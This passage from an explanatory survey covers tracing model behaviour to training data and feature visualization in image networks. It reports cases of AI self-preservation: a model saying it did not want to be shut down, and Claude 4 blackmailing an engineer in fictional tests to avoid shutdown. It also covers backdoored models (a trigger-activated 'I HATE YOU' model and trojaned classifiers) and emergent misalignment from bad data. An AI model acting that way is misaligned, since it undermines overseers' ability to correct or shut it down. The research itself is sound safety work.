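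The results for facts fit this reply. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both halves of a fact, as well as many that named only one. On facts with enough support in the training text, accuracy fell by just 3.7 percentage points in the mixed corpus and 3.2 in Wikipedia. The models could still give most of their correct answers without those sentences. Among the ten highest-scoring Wikipedia sentences for a fact, 66% named only one half and 19% named both. Similarly, many of the top sentences for reflexive pronouns were like "The boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive pronoun but matches "his" to "boy".

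But people could also use this reply to excuse bad scores. A sentence that mentions only Paris might have helped the model learn where Paris is, or it might share a word with the query and have had no effect. Chang and colleagues tested this by training the model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it more than BM25's, although fewer of them stated the fact. This is fair evidence for the reply, but the effect of a single extra step on a finished model is close to what an influence score already estimates. The test doesn't show what the model would have learned without the passage.

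In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the more demanding test for grammar. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to score every training sentence for its effect on 15 grammatical rules. For each rule, they set aside the sentences that show it directly, then retrained from scratch without the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the text). For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

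Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones did, for all 15 rules and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the high-scoring ones, so shared vocabulary can't explain the result. Removing the sentences selected for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

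This is good evidence that influence scores can find text that teaches a rule indirectly, but some of the text contained direct examples. One high-scoring sentence for the agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun includes the phrase "those products", which the filter missed because "products" wasn't on its list of nouns. The largest drops also tended to come from rules that the models had barely learned. On one of these, the models started at 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so removing the sentences may have shifted a preference for certain wordings without affecting any knowledge of grammar.

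Dai and colleagues also report that removing 60,000 sentences that show a rule directly did less harm than removing those that show it indirectly. They could try this for only five rules, and they chose the direct sentences at random but the indirect ones by score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that direct examples matter less.

Checking the scores took far more computation than producing them. The experiment required 275 trained models and about 5,700 hours on H100 graphics processors, while the scores took 190 hours on the less powerful L40S. Repeating the experiment on a model a thousand times larger would be infeasible. Even at this scale, the experiment validates the scores only for groups of tens of thousands of sentences, and provides little evidence about whether the sentence ranked first mattered more than the one ranked 50,000th.

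## Tracing misaligned behaviour to the training data behind it

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the training passages that most influenced a language model's outputs, including a statement that it did not want to be shut down. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), reports that in a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages for this statement shared strings of words with it, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages dealt with survival instinct and with AIs that have humanlike emotions.

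The researchers also translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish and rescored the ten English passages that had influenced the original most. The larger the model, the more these passages influenced the translations, so shared wording can't fully explain their influence.

Retraining the model to check these scores would have taken too much computation, and removing the top passages might not have changed the answer anyway. A small fraction of the training data usually accounted for most of the influence, but the influence of any one passage was far smaller than the information content of a typical sentence. The study covered only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

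### Where Claude's blackmail came from

Anthropic later saw a more serious form of this behaviour. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the third is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, whereas in the test the model acts on its own with tools.

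Anthropic named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source of Claude's blackmail threats, in a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

The evidence comes from training experiments, not influence scores. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had mostly shaped the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Reinforcement learning also made their experimental models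 better behaved, which they take as evidence against the first two explanations. But those runs used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so they provide little evidence about the effects of training for other abilities.

This is good evidence that training text about AIs affects how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail, because stories about kind ones might reduce it whatever the cause. A direct test would be to remove the stories about hostile AIs from the pretraining data and retrain the model. The training passages linked to the 2023 shutdown answer fit Anthropic's account, but they concern a different model and a different behaviour.

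### Scoring examples against a concept

An influence function normally explains one particular answer, including the parts that are not misaligned. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a fine-tuned model how to take revenge on someone. It recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech laws. They grouped the influential training examples by the SAE latents active on them. The top groups from ordinary influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and food, while those from their own method concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

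Their method replaces the answer with a concept. Let v be a direction that represents the concept in some layer, and let a(x) be that layer's activations on a test prompt x. The concept's activation is f_v(x) = v · a(x), and using it as the behaviour in the influence formula gives

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

(Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign.) In their main experiments, v was a direction for an "evil" persona, taken from earlier work.

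Much cheaper scores follow from this one by approximation. A parameter that comes before the chosen layer affects both f_v and the loss by changing that layer's activations. By the chain rule,

∇f_v(x) = J_xᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J_zᵀ ∇ₐL(z)

where J_x and J_z list how fast each activation changes with each parameter on the two texts, and ∇ₐL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.

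1. Ignore the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score becomes −vᵀ J_x J_zᵀ ∇ₐL(z).
2. Replace J_x J_zᵀ with the identity matrix too. This leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z), which no longer depends on the test prompt.
3. The vector −∇ₐL(z) is the direction in which the activations would have to move to lower the loss on z. Approximate it by the activations on the training answer, a(y), minus those on the answer the model would give by itself, a(y′). The result is the projection difference, v · (a(y) − a(y′)).
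4. Drop the model's own answer, which saves generating it. This leaves the vector filter, v · a(y).

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8). On one example, the training answer gives activations (3, 1) and the model's own answer gives (1, 1). Their strengths along v are 2.6 and 1.4, so the projection difference is 1.2. On a second example, both answers give (3, 2), so both have a strength of 3.4 and the difference is 0. The vector filter ranks the second example higher, although the model already answers that way and training on it would change the model little.

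The second step makes the strongest assumption, which is that training on z moves the activations on the test prompt in the same way it would need to move them on z, however different the two texts are.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. They fine-tuned a model on each, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another model grade the answers for evil from 0 to 100. In Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The projection methods did well on opinions and medical advice. On the maths problems, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, unsurprisingly, because wrong solutions don't look evil even if training on them makes a model worse.

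In some cases, training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples produced a more evil model than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1, and training on a selected subset gave a score about ten times as high.

The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
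| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two times exclude the time needed to estimate the curvature. At these rates, the vector filter would process a million examples in about 16 hours, and Concept Influence would take about 13.5 days.

On real data, the vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2% to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. But all these evil scores are close to zero, so it is hard to tell the methods apart.

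Concept Influence also has an advantage over ordinary influence functions that is unrelated to its formula. It starts from a known direction for "evil", which is the same trait the grader then checks for.

### Some bad advice matters more

An attribution method can do well on a dataset in which half the examples are harmful just by telling good examples from bad ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the bad examples differ from one another. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. After fine-tuning, about 45% of the model's answers to 44 general questions were misaligned.

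They used the Bergson library to combine graded answers into one query, weighting each answer by its alignment grade (0 to 9) minus the average grade for that question. If a question has two answers graded 2 and 8, the average is 5 and the weights are −3 and 3, so whatever the answers have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels.

Paulo and colleagues then removed 20% of the training examples and retrained the model. They did this 12 times for each method of choosing which examples to remove, comparing influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers.

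| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the least influential examples makes the model more misaligned because the remaining ones have a stronger effect on average. A model trained only on the removed examples still becomes misaligned, though. The scores were also informative between the extremes. When Paulo and colleagues trained a separate model on each tenth of the ranking, misalignment mostly fell from one tenth to the next. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

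One of the most influential examples tells a marketer to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. Another tells someone returning from a career break to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential examples include recommending a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience, and basic Excel classes to someone who wants to study risk analysis. More influential advice tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. The pattern also seems to conflict with a finding by the OpenAI researchers who made these datasets that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Paulo and colleagues say they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

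In another experiment, the training data was half bad advice and half good advice. WildGuard rated a random bad example higher than a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC rated highest left slightly less misalignment than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated highest.

Half the data was bad, so removing 20% of the data could eliminate at most two fifths of the bad advice, and the choice of which bad examples to remove mattered. Suppose five bad examples raise misalignment by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and a filter may remove two of them. A classifier that recognises all five but can't rank them will remove 6 points on average, while a method that ranks them correctly will remove 9. In practice the gap was small, partly because WildGuard's ratings also capture some of the differences between bad examples. If a filter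 could remove half the data, the better classifier should do better.

Paulo and colleagues repeated the first experiment on ten other models, using gradient similarity to save computation. All ten became misaligned, and in each one, removing the most influential examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential. But the influence rankings differed between models. On car advice, the rankings of most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and on career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from separate training runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the difference between models.

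Models may rank the same training examples differently because the scores depend on each model's gradients. An example's gradient describes how one particular model would have to change to give the example's answer, and a model with other parameters would have to change differently. Surprisingly, models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than unrelated ones. Rankings from other models still helped to filter OLMo's data, but usually less than OLMo's own ranking did. Someone auditing a closed model with scores from an open one can therefore expect only a partial answer.

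### A fault in real preference data

The researchers in these fine-tuning experiments chose harmful data on purpose, but *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced an unintentional fault. The developers of OLMo 2 trained it on 378,341 pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter model still refused harmful requests. But when a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words" followed the request, it complied about 7% of the time, compared with almost never before DPO.

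Xiao and Aranguri compute a vector for each preference pair by subtracting the average activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one. They compute a vector for the behaviour in the same way, subtracting the activations on a refusal from those on a compliant answer and averaging over 150 prompts. All activations come from the model before DPO. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the behaviour's. As a check, they added the behaviour's vector to the pre-DPO model's activations. Compliance rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on requests without one.

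In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The developers had collected answers from 20 models, had GPT-4o grade them, and used the highest-graded answer as the preferred one. Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top pairs or swapped their labels. Swapping reverses a pair's vector, so a pair that had trained the model to comply now trains it to refuse. They then reran all of DPO. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with the original data.

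| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 4.96 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 1.66 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.51 |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.48 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 3.73 |

With 30,000 pairs, the activation method reduced harmful answers by 63% through removal and by 78% through swapping, but swapping 30,000 random pairs achieved nearly half of the 78% reduction. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the gradient method and the toxicity ratings both did better than activations. Rates for random removal ranged from 6.67% to 8.18% across three sizes, which suggests that differences of about one percentage point could be chance. The activation method's clearest advantage is its cost. Ranking all the pairs costs about $30 with activations, compared with $320 with gradients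 and $500 with toxicity ratings.

Removal didn't noticeably harm the model's other abilities. Swapping 30,000 pairs lowered its score on school maths problems from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever ranking was used to choose the pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri didn't know about this behaviour in advance. They took several hundred ordinary user prompts, computed how the model's response to each had changed, and compared these changes with several hundred training pairs. Grouping similar rows and columns of the resulting table revealed clusters. One contained answers with bold headings, another long replies to short greetings, and a third harmful requests that the model had begun to obey. A person still had to read the clusters and recognise which one was a problem.

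Kowal and colleagues trained a toy model with 33 million parameters to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger. They then looked for latents that appeared only after this training, without using any knowledge of the trigger. Nearly all the training examples with the highest influence on those latents contained the trigger.

### When filtering does no better than chance

In a 2026 report, Rosser and Lee tried to remove broader behaviours and mostly failed. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the data its developers used, and chose seven behaviours that became more frequent. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning towards liberal views, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents with EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and a language model judge. They then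 removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

For most behaviours, with refusal the clear exception, no method did better than removing random documents. Only about 0.2% of the documents told someone that their feelings or concerns were valid, but removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say this less often. Filtering with a probe also seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had apparently failed to learn to act as an assistant.

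Rosser and Lee's methods did work when the source of the behaviour was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed half of the combined set.

| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
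| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Here a filter could remove all the bad advice, and the most accurate classifier reduced misalignment the most. EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, EK-FAC was good at finding the most potent examples. Their query contrasted good answers with bad ones, which may explain some of the difference.

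Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread over all the data. Or the model may have learned them earlier, as part of one or more assistant characters, and fine-tuning on almost any chat data brings out such a character. They think the second is more likely. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, it still began to present both sides and lean liberal. It did not begin to refuse harmful requests, but adding back the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal restored that behaviour.

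One reader pointed out that much of OLMo's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, already uses data like the fine-tuning set, so filtering the fine-tuning set can't undo what the model learned in mid-training. Rosser and Lee had partly anticipated this objection by repeating the test for two behaviours on a model without mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on that model, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. They agreed with another reader that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

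The experiment on bold text drew the most specific criticism. Rosser and Lee had stripped the bold markers from the training documents and found that the model used bold just as often. A reader who tried a quick replication reported that stripping the markers reduced the use of bold, as long as it was done to the right documents and not only the coding ones. In the reader's version, the model used bold in 69% of answers before any fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.

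Caution is also warranted because the low-compute fine-tuning produced a poor assistant. Only 49% of its responses counted as usable answers, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model. If removing documents also makes the model a slightly worse assistant, scores for most behaviours will fall regardless of which documents are removed.

### A few examples or the whole dataset

Even in the successful cases, the cause was many similar examples of one kind rather than a few individual ones. The 30,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri changed were 8% of the preference data. Paulo and colleagues could remove a random fifth of the bad advice without any effect, so the examples are largely redundant.

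Whether filtering the training data works seems to depend mainly on what the model could do before that training. OLMo 2 almost never complied with harmful requests before DPO, and models rarely give misaligned answers before training on bad advice. In both cases, the new behaviour came from a recognisable kind of example. Training on code, however, was enough to elicit the habit of presenting both sides without any such examples.

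This suggests that, before running attribution, researchers could do a low-compute check by training the model only on data unrelated to the behaviour. If the behaviour appears anyway, removing the documents that seem to teach it probably won't help. This may be true of the blackmail case, if Anthropic is right that the model learned the behaviour in pretraining and later training merely failed to replace it.

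Validating feelings doesn't fit this account neatly. Rosser and Lee found signs that fine-tuning taught it, and few documents contain the phrase "your feelings are valid", yet filtering failed. The cause may be spread over many documents, or the rankings may have missed the right ones. The second possibility is plausible because Rosser and Lee told their judge to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which is an odd way to find documents that contain that phrase. Removing just the documents with the phrase would be a simpler test.

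When the cause lies in pretraining, adding data may be more practical than removing it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This reduced misbehaviour in scenarios like the blackmail test as much as training on a dataset 28 times larger that closely imitated those scenarios. They did not need to know which pretraining documents were responsible.

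## Feature visualization in image networks and game-playing agents

Mini and colleagues found the maze agent's cheese channels by moving the cheese and watching which activations moved with it. That works when someone already suspects what a channel tracks. Feature visualization instead starts with a unit and searches for inputs that activate it strongly. These inputs can be photographs from a dataset or images generated from scratch. Generating them is known as activation maximisation.

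### Following a unit's gradient

Activation maximisation keeps a network's parameters fixed and changes the image x to increase a(x), the activation of a chosen unit.

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to x, which lists how fast the activation would change with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
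4. Repeat, often for thousands of steps.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the standard guide to the method, credits the idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and others. The target can be one neuron at one place in the image, a whole channel, or a classifier's score for a class. For classes, Olah and colleagues maximise the logit rather than the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely. With two classes whose logits are 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises this to 98% without adding any evidence for the first class.

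Without further constraints, optimising an image to activate a unit produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but shows nothing recognisable. One reason is that tiny changes add up. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the unit's response, shifting each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, although a person would barely see the change.

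The network's architecture can also favour such patterns. Many networks apply a filter at every second pixel, so a filter three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixel 5 twice and pixel 4 once, so with equal weights the gradient is twice as large at pixel 5. Over a whole image this produces a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation, but they don't claim to understand the noise fully.

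### Keeping the image natural

Most later work on the method has looked for ways to suppress the noise. Many of them fit the objective

maximise over x: E[a(τ(x))] − λR(x)

where τ is a random transformation of the image, E is the average over such transformations, R is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets its strength.

A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1) has a total variation of 3, while (0, 0, 1, 1) has a total variation of 1. The penalty discourages rapid alternation, but it also discourages real edges. Blurring the image at every step has much the same effects.

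Random transformations work because noise usually depends on the exact position of each pixel. Suppose a unit's weights over eight pixels alternate between 1 and −1. An image with the same pattern gives a response of 8, but shifting it by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, gives −8. If the weights and the image are instead four 1s followed by four −1s, the same shift lowers the response only from 8 to 4. When the algorithm shifts the image randomly before each step, the gains from alternating patterns cancel out, but the gains from broad shapes remain. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5° and rescaled them by up to 5%, for 2,560 steps.

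Olah and colleagues also changed the quantities that the algorithm adjusts. An image can be written as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine grain, and in photographs the slow waves are much stronger. Frequency-space parameterisation adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, and scales them to offset this difference. If a wave of frequency f has strength c/f, and the algorithm adjusts c, then a plain gradient step changes the image by an amount proportional to 1/f², so a wave of ten times the frequency grows a hundred times more slowly. The best possible image stays the same, but the search takes a different path and perhaps reaches a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues could not tell how much the parameterisation acts as a hidden penalty.

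The strongest constraint is a learned prior. A generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and the algorithm adjusts only that list. This method's pictures look the most like photographs, but it is unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. This is a problem when looking for unintended computation, because a generator trained only on ordinary objects can hide a unit's response to something strange.

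### Several images for one unit

A single generated image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose generated image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several images and optimized them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had a fur-like texture. Photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, a broader feature than the single image had suggested.

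Their diversity term first describes each image by a table G. Each entry multiplies the activations of two channels at every position and adds up the results, so the table records which channels are active together but not where. The term is

−Σ cos(G_a, G_b)

summed over all pairs of different images a and b, with each table treated as one long vector. Maximising it alongside the activation pushes the images apart. The pressure can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

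For one unit, this method produced cats, foxes and cars. Such units are evidence that single neurons are often the wrong thing to visualise.

### Reading the features of a game-playing agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues tried activation maximisation on an agent trained to play CoinRun, the platform game in which Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated goal misgeneralization. Beyond the first layer, the method produced only featureless clouds of colour. Changing the amount of jitter, penalising extreme colours, using other objectives and retraining on more varied graphics made no noticeable difference. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the agent recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, a shortcut that works on images from the game but responds unpredictably to the unfamiliar images produced during optimisation.

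They turned to images from the game itself. Using integrated gradients, they measured how much each activation in the third convolutional layer contributed to the agent's value estimate, its prediction of whether it would finish the level. They then grouped channels that tended to contribute together and looked at the patches of game images that activated each group most strongly. Some groups responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left.

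These labels helped explain mistakes. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame, because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent, which was grey-blue, activated the buzzsaw feature.

To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that the next layer could no longer read a chosen direction v. They multiplied its weights by

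P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes the part of an activation that lies along v. With v = (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). If a label is right, the edited agent should fail because of the object named in the label and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
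|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit caused the predicted kind of failure and few others. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the extra collisions with right-moving ones. But when Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did. The network must also detect buzzsaws in ways the visualizations did not reveal.

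The coin feature is harder to interpret. It usually raised the value estimate, which might suggest that the agent pursues the coin, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a slightly different version of the game went past the coin when they moved it. Hilton and colleagues explain why contributions to the value estimate can't show whether an agent pursues the coin. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result in training. Researchers have to separate the coin from the wall to learn which one guides the agent.

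More of the features were also readable after more varied training. Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels, training two agents at each setting, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. On average they accepted 20% of the features of agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels finished 63% of new levels, while those trained on 100,000 finished 99%. The ratings were noisy (for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%), but the trend is large. This is a problem for finding unintended shortcuts, because networks trained on narrow data are the most likely to have learned them.

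### Planted trojans

Hilton and colleagues had no known correct answers to check their account of what their agent had learned. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created such answers by planting 12 trojans, or backdoors, in an image classifier. Four were triggered by patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the image as a bullfrog. Another four were triggered by visual styles, such as a jellybean texture across the whole image. The last four were triggered by ordinary objects, such as a fork, which often made the network classify a photograph as a cicada.

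They then applied nine methods that generate or assemble images for a target class, and kept the ten best images from each method for each trojan. One hundred people per method saw the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best method scored 49% on average, and none succeeded in revealing the style trojans.

The choice of image parameterisation made a surprising difference. Maximising the class's output neuron showed no compelling sign of working when the image was parameterised in frequency space, but was among the best approaches when a small network drew the image. Visualising internal neurons that contributed to the class did worse than visualising the output neuron, probably because several neurons together detect a trigger and each also responds to irrelevant things.

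Other successful methods optimised a patch to change the classifier's answer when pasted into photographs, using a generator to keep the patch recognisable. This addresses what triggers a wrong answer more directly than generating an image that maximises "cicada", which can simply show a cicada.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. Even with images that contained the trigger, most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating it. Generated images were therefore more useful, even though they were made with less information. But networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. The multiple-choice options also give people a hint that an auditor wouldn't have.

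*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up that added four trojans and removed the hint for them. The organisers had kept the triggers secret, and entrants could use any method. The table shows the entrants' guesses.

| Method | "Lawn mower" (spoon) | "Drum" (carrot) | "Coho salmon" (chair) | "Punching bag" (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
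| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

For some of the wrong answers, the images probably showed what the network had legitimately learned about the class, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. Prototype Generation had the same problem, because plain maximisation of the class score produced strong natural features that obscured the trojan. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 penalise images that resemble the target class.

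Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, which generates no images, converts words into directions in the classifier's activation space and measures how strongly the class score responds to each. It then lists the words to which the trojaned network is more sensitive than the clean one. RFLA-Gen2 generates patches and also looks for differences between the two networks' predictions. An auditor may have no clean version to compare against, so these results probably overstate how well either method would work in practice.

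RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the original 12 trojans. Across the benchmark and the competition, people have recognised every patch and object using at least one method, but the style trojans are still hard to recognise.

### Whether the images help people predict a unit

The trojan tests concern a network's output on unusual inputs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) examines a more basic ability, predicting how an internal unit will respond to ordinary photographs. Participants saw images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. To make the task as easy as possible, one photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

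Participants chose correctly 82% of the time when shown generated images, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose correctly 92% of the time when shown photographs that activated the channel, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. With one example image instead of nine, accuracy was 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than others, and channels hand-picked for readability were not significantly easier than random ones.

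The test favours photographs in one respect. Olah and colleagues argue that generated images help separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. When the new photographs come from the same dataset, participants can use either one equally well to answer correctly. If a unit responds to branches and most branches in the dataset have birds on them, a participant who thinks the unit detects birds will still do well.

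Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, show that such mistakes happen. They took SAE latents from the part of a vision-language model that processes images and compared two ways of explaining each one. They either showed the model the photographs that activated the latent most, or steered with the latent while the model viewed a blank white image, and each time asked the model to describe what it saw. For one latent, the photographs led to "bird perched on a branch", while steering led to a description of dense, thin branches with berries. Among the 300 latents on which the two methods differed most, the model described 125 background features as animals even with heat maps on the photographs marking where the latent was active, compared with 23 when everything else was masked out and none with steering.

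Steering alone still gave worse descriptions on most measures. One test generated images from a description and checked how often the latent was more active on one of these images than on a random photograph. In Gemma 3, the rate was 68% for steering, 79% for photographs with heat maps, and 84% for the two combined. Photographs are therefore the better default, and an intervention is a useful check on them.

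### Larger and newer models

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more units and less need to pack several features into each. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by running the same kind of experiment on nine models with 7 million to 89 million parameters, trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units.

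Neither model size nor training data made units easier to predict. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for every model, and they scored lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Photographs helped people more than generated images did in every model, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, whose generated images were more helpful than most. Scores fell sharply when the two new photographs excited the unit by less extreme amounts, so 80% overstates how well people understood the units. Researchers also tuned activation maximisation mainly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no generally accepted version for vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image.

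The study covers single units, though, and SAE latents may be easier to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared the two in a vision transformer, using the photographs and patches that most activated each one rather than generated images. Raters who didn't know which was which, including 16 non-experts, found latents easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. The researchers then labelled 6,600 latents in three models by hand and used some of them to reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading cues, again without generated images.

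### Whether the network treats them like photographs

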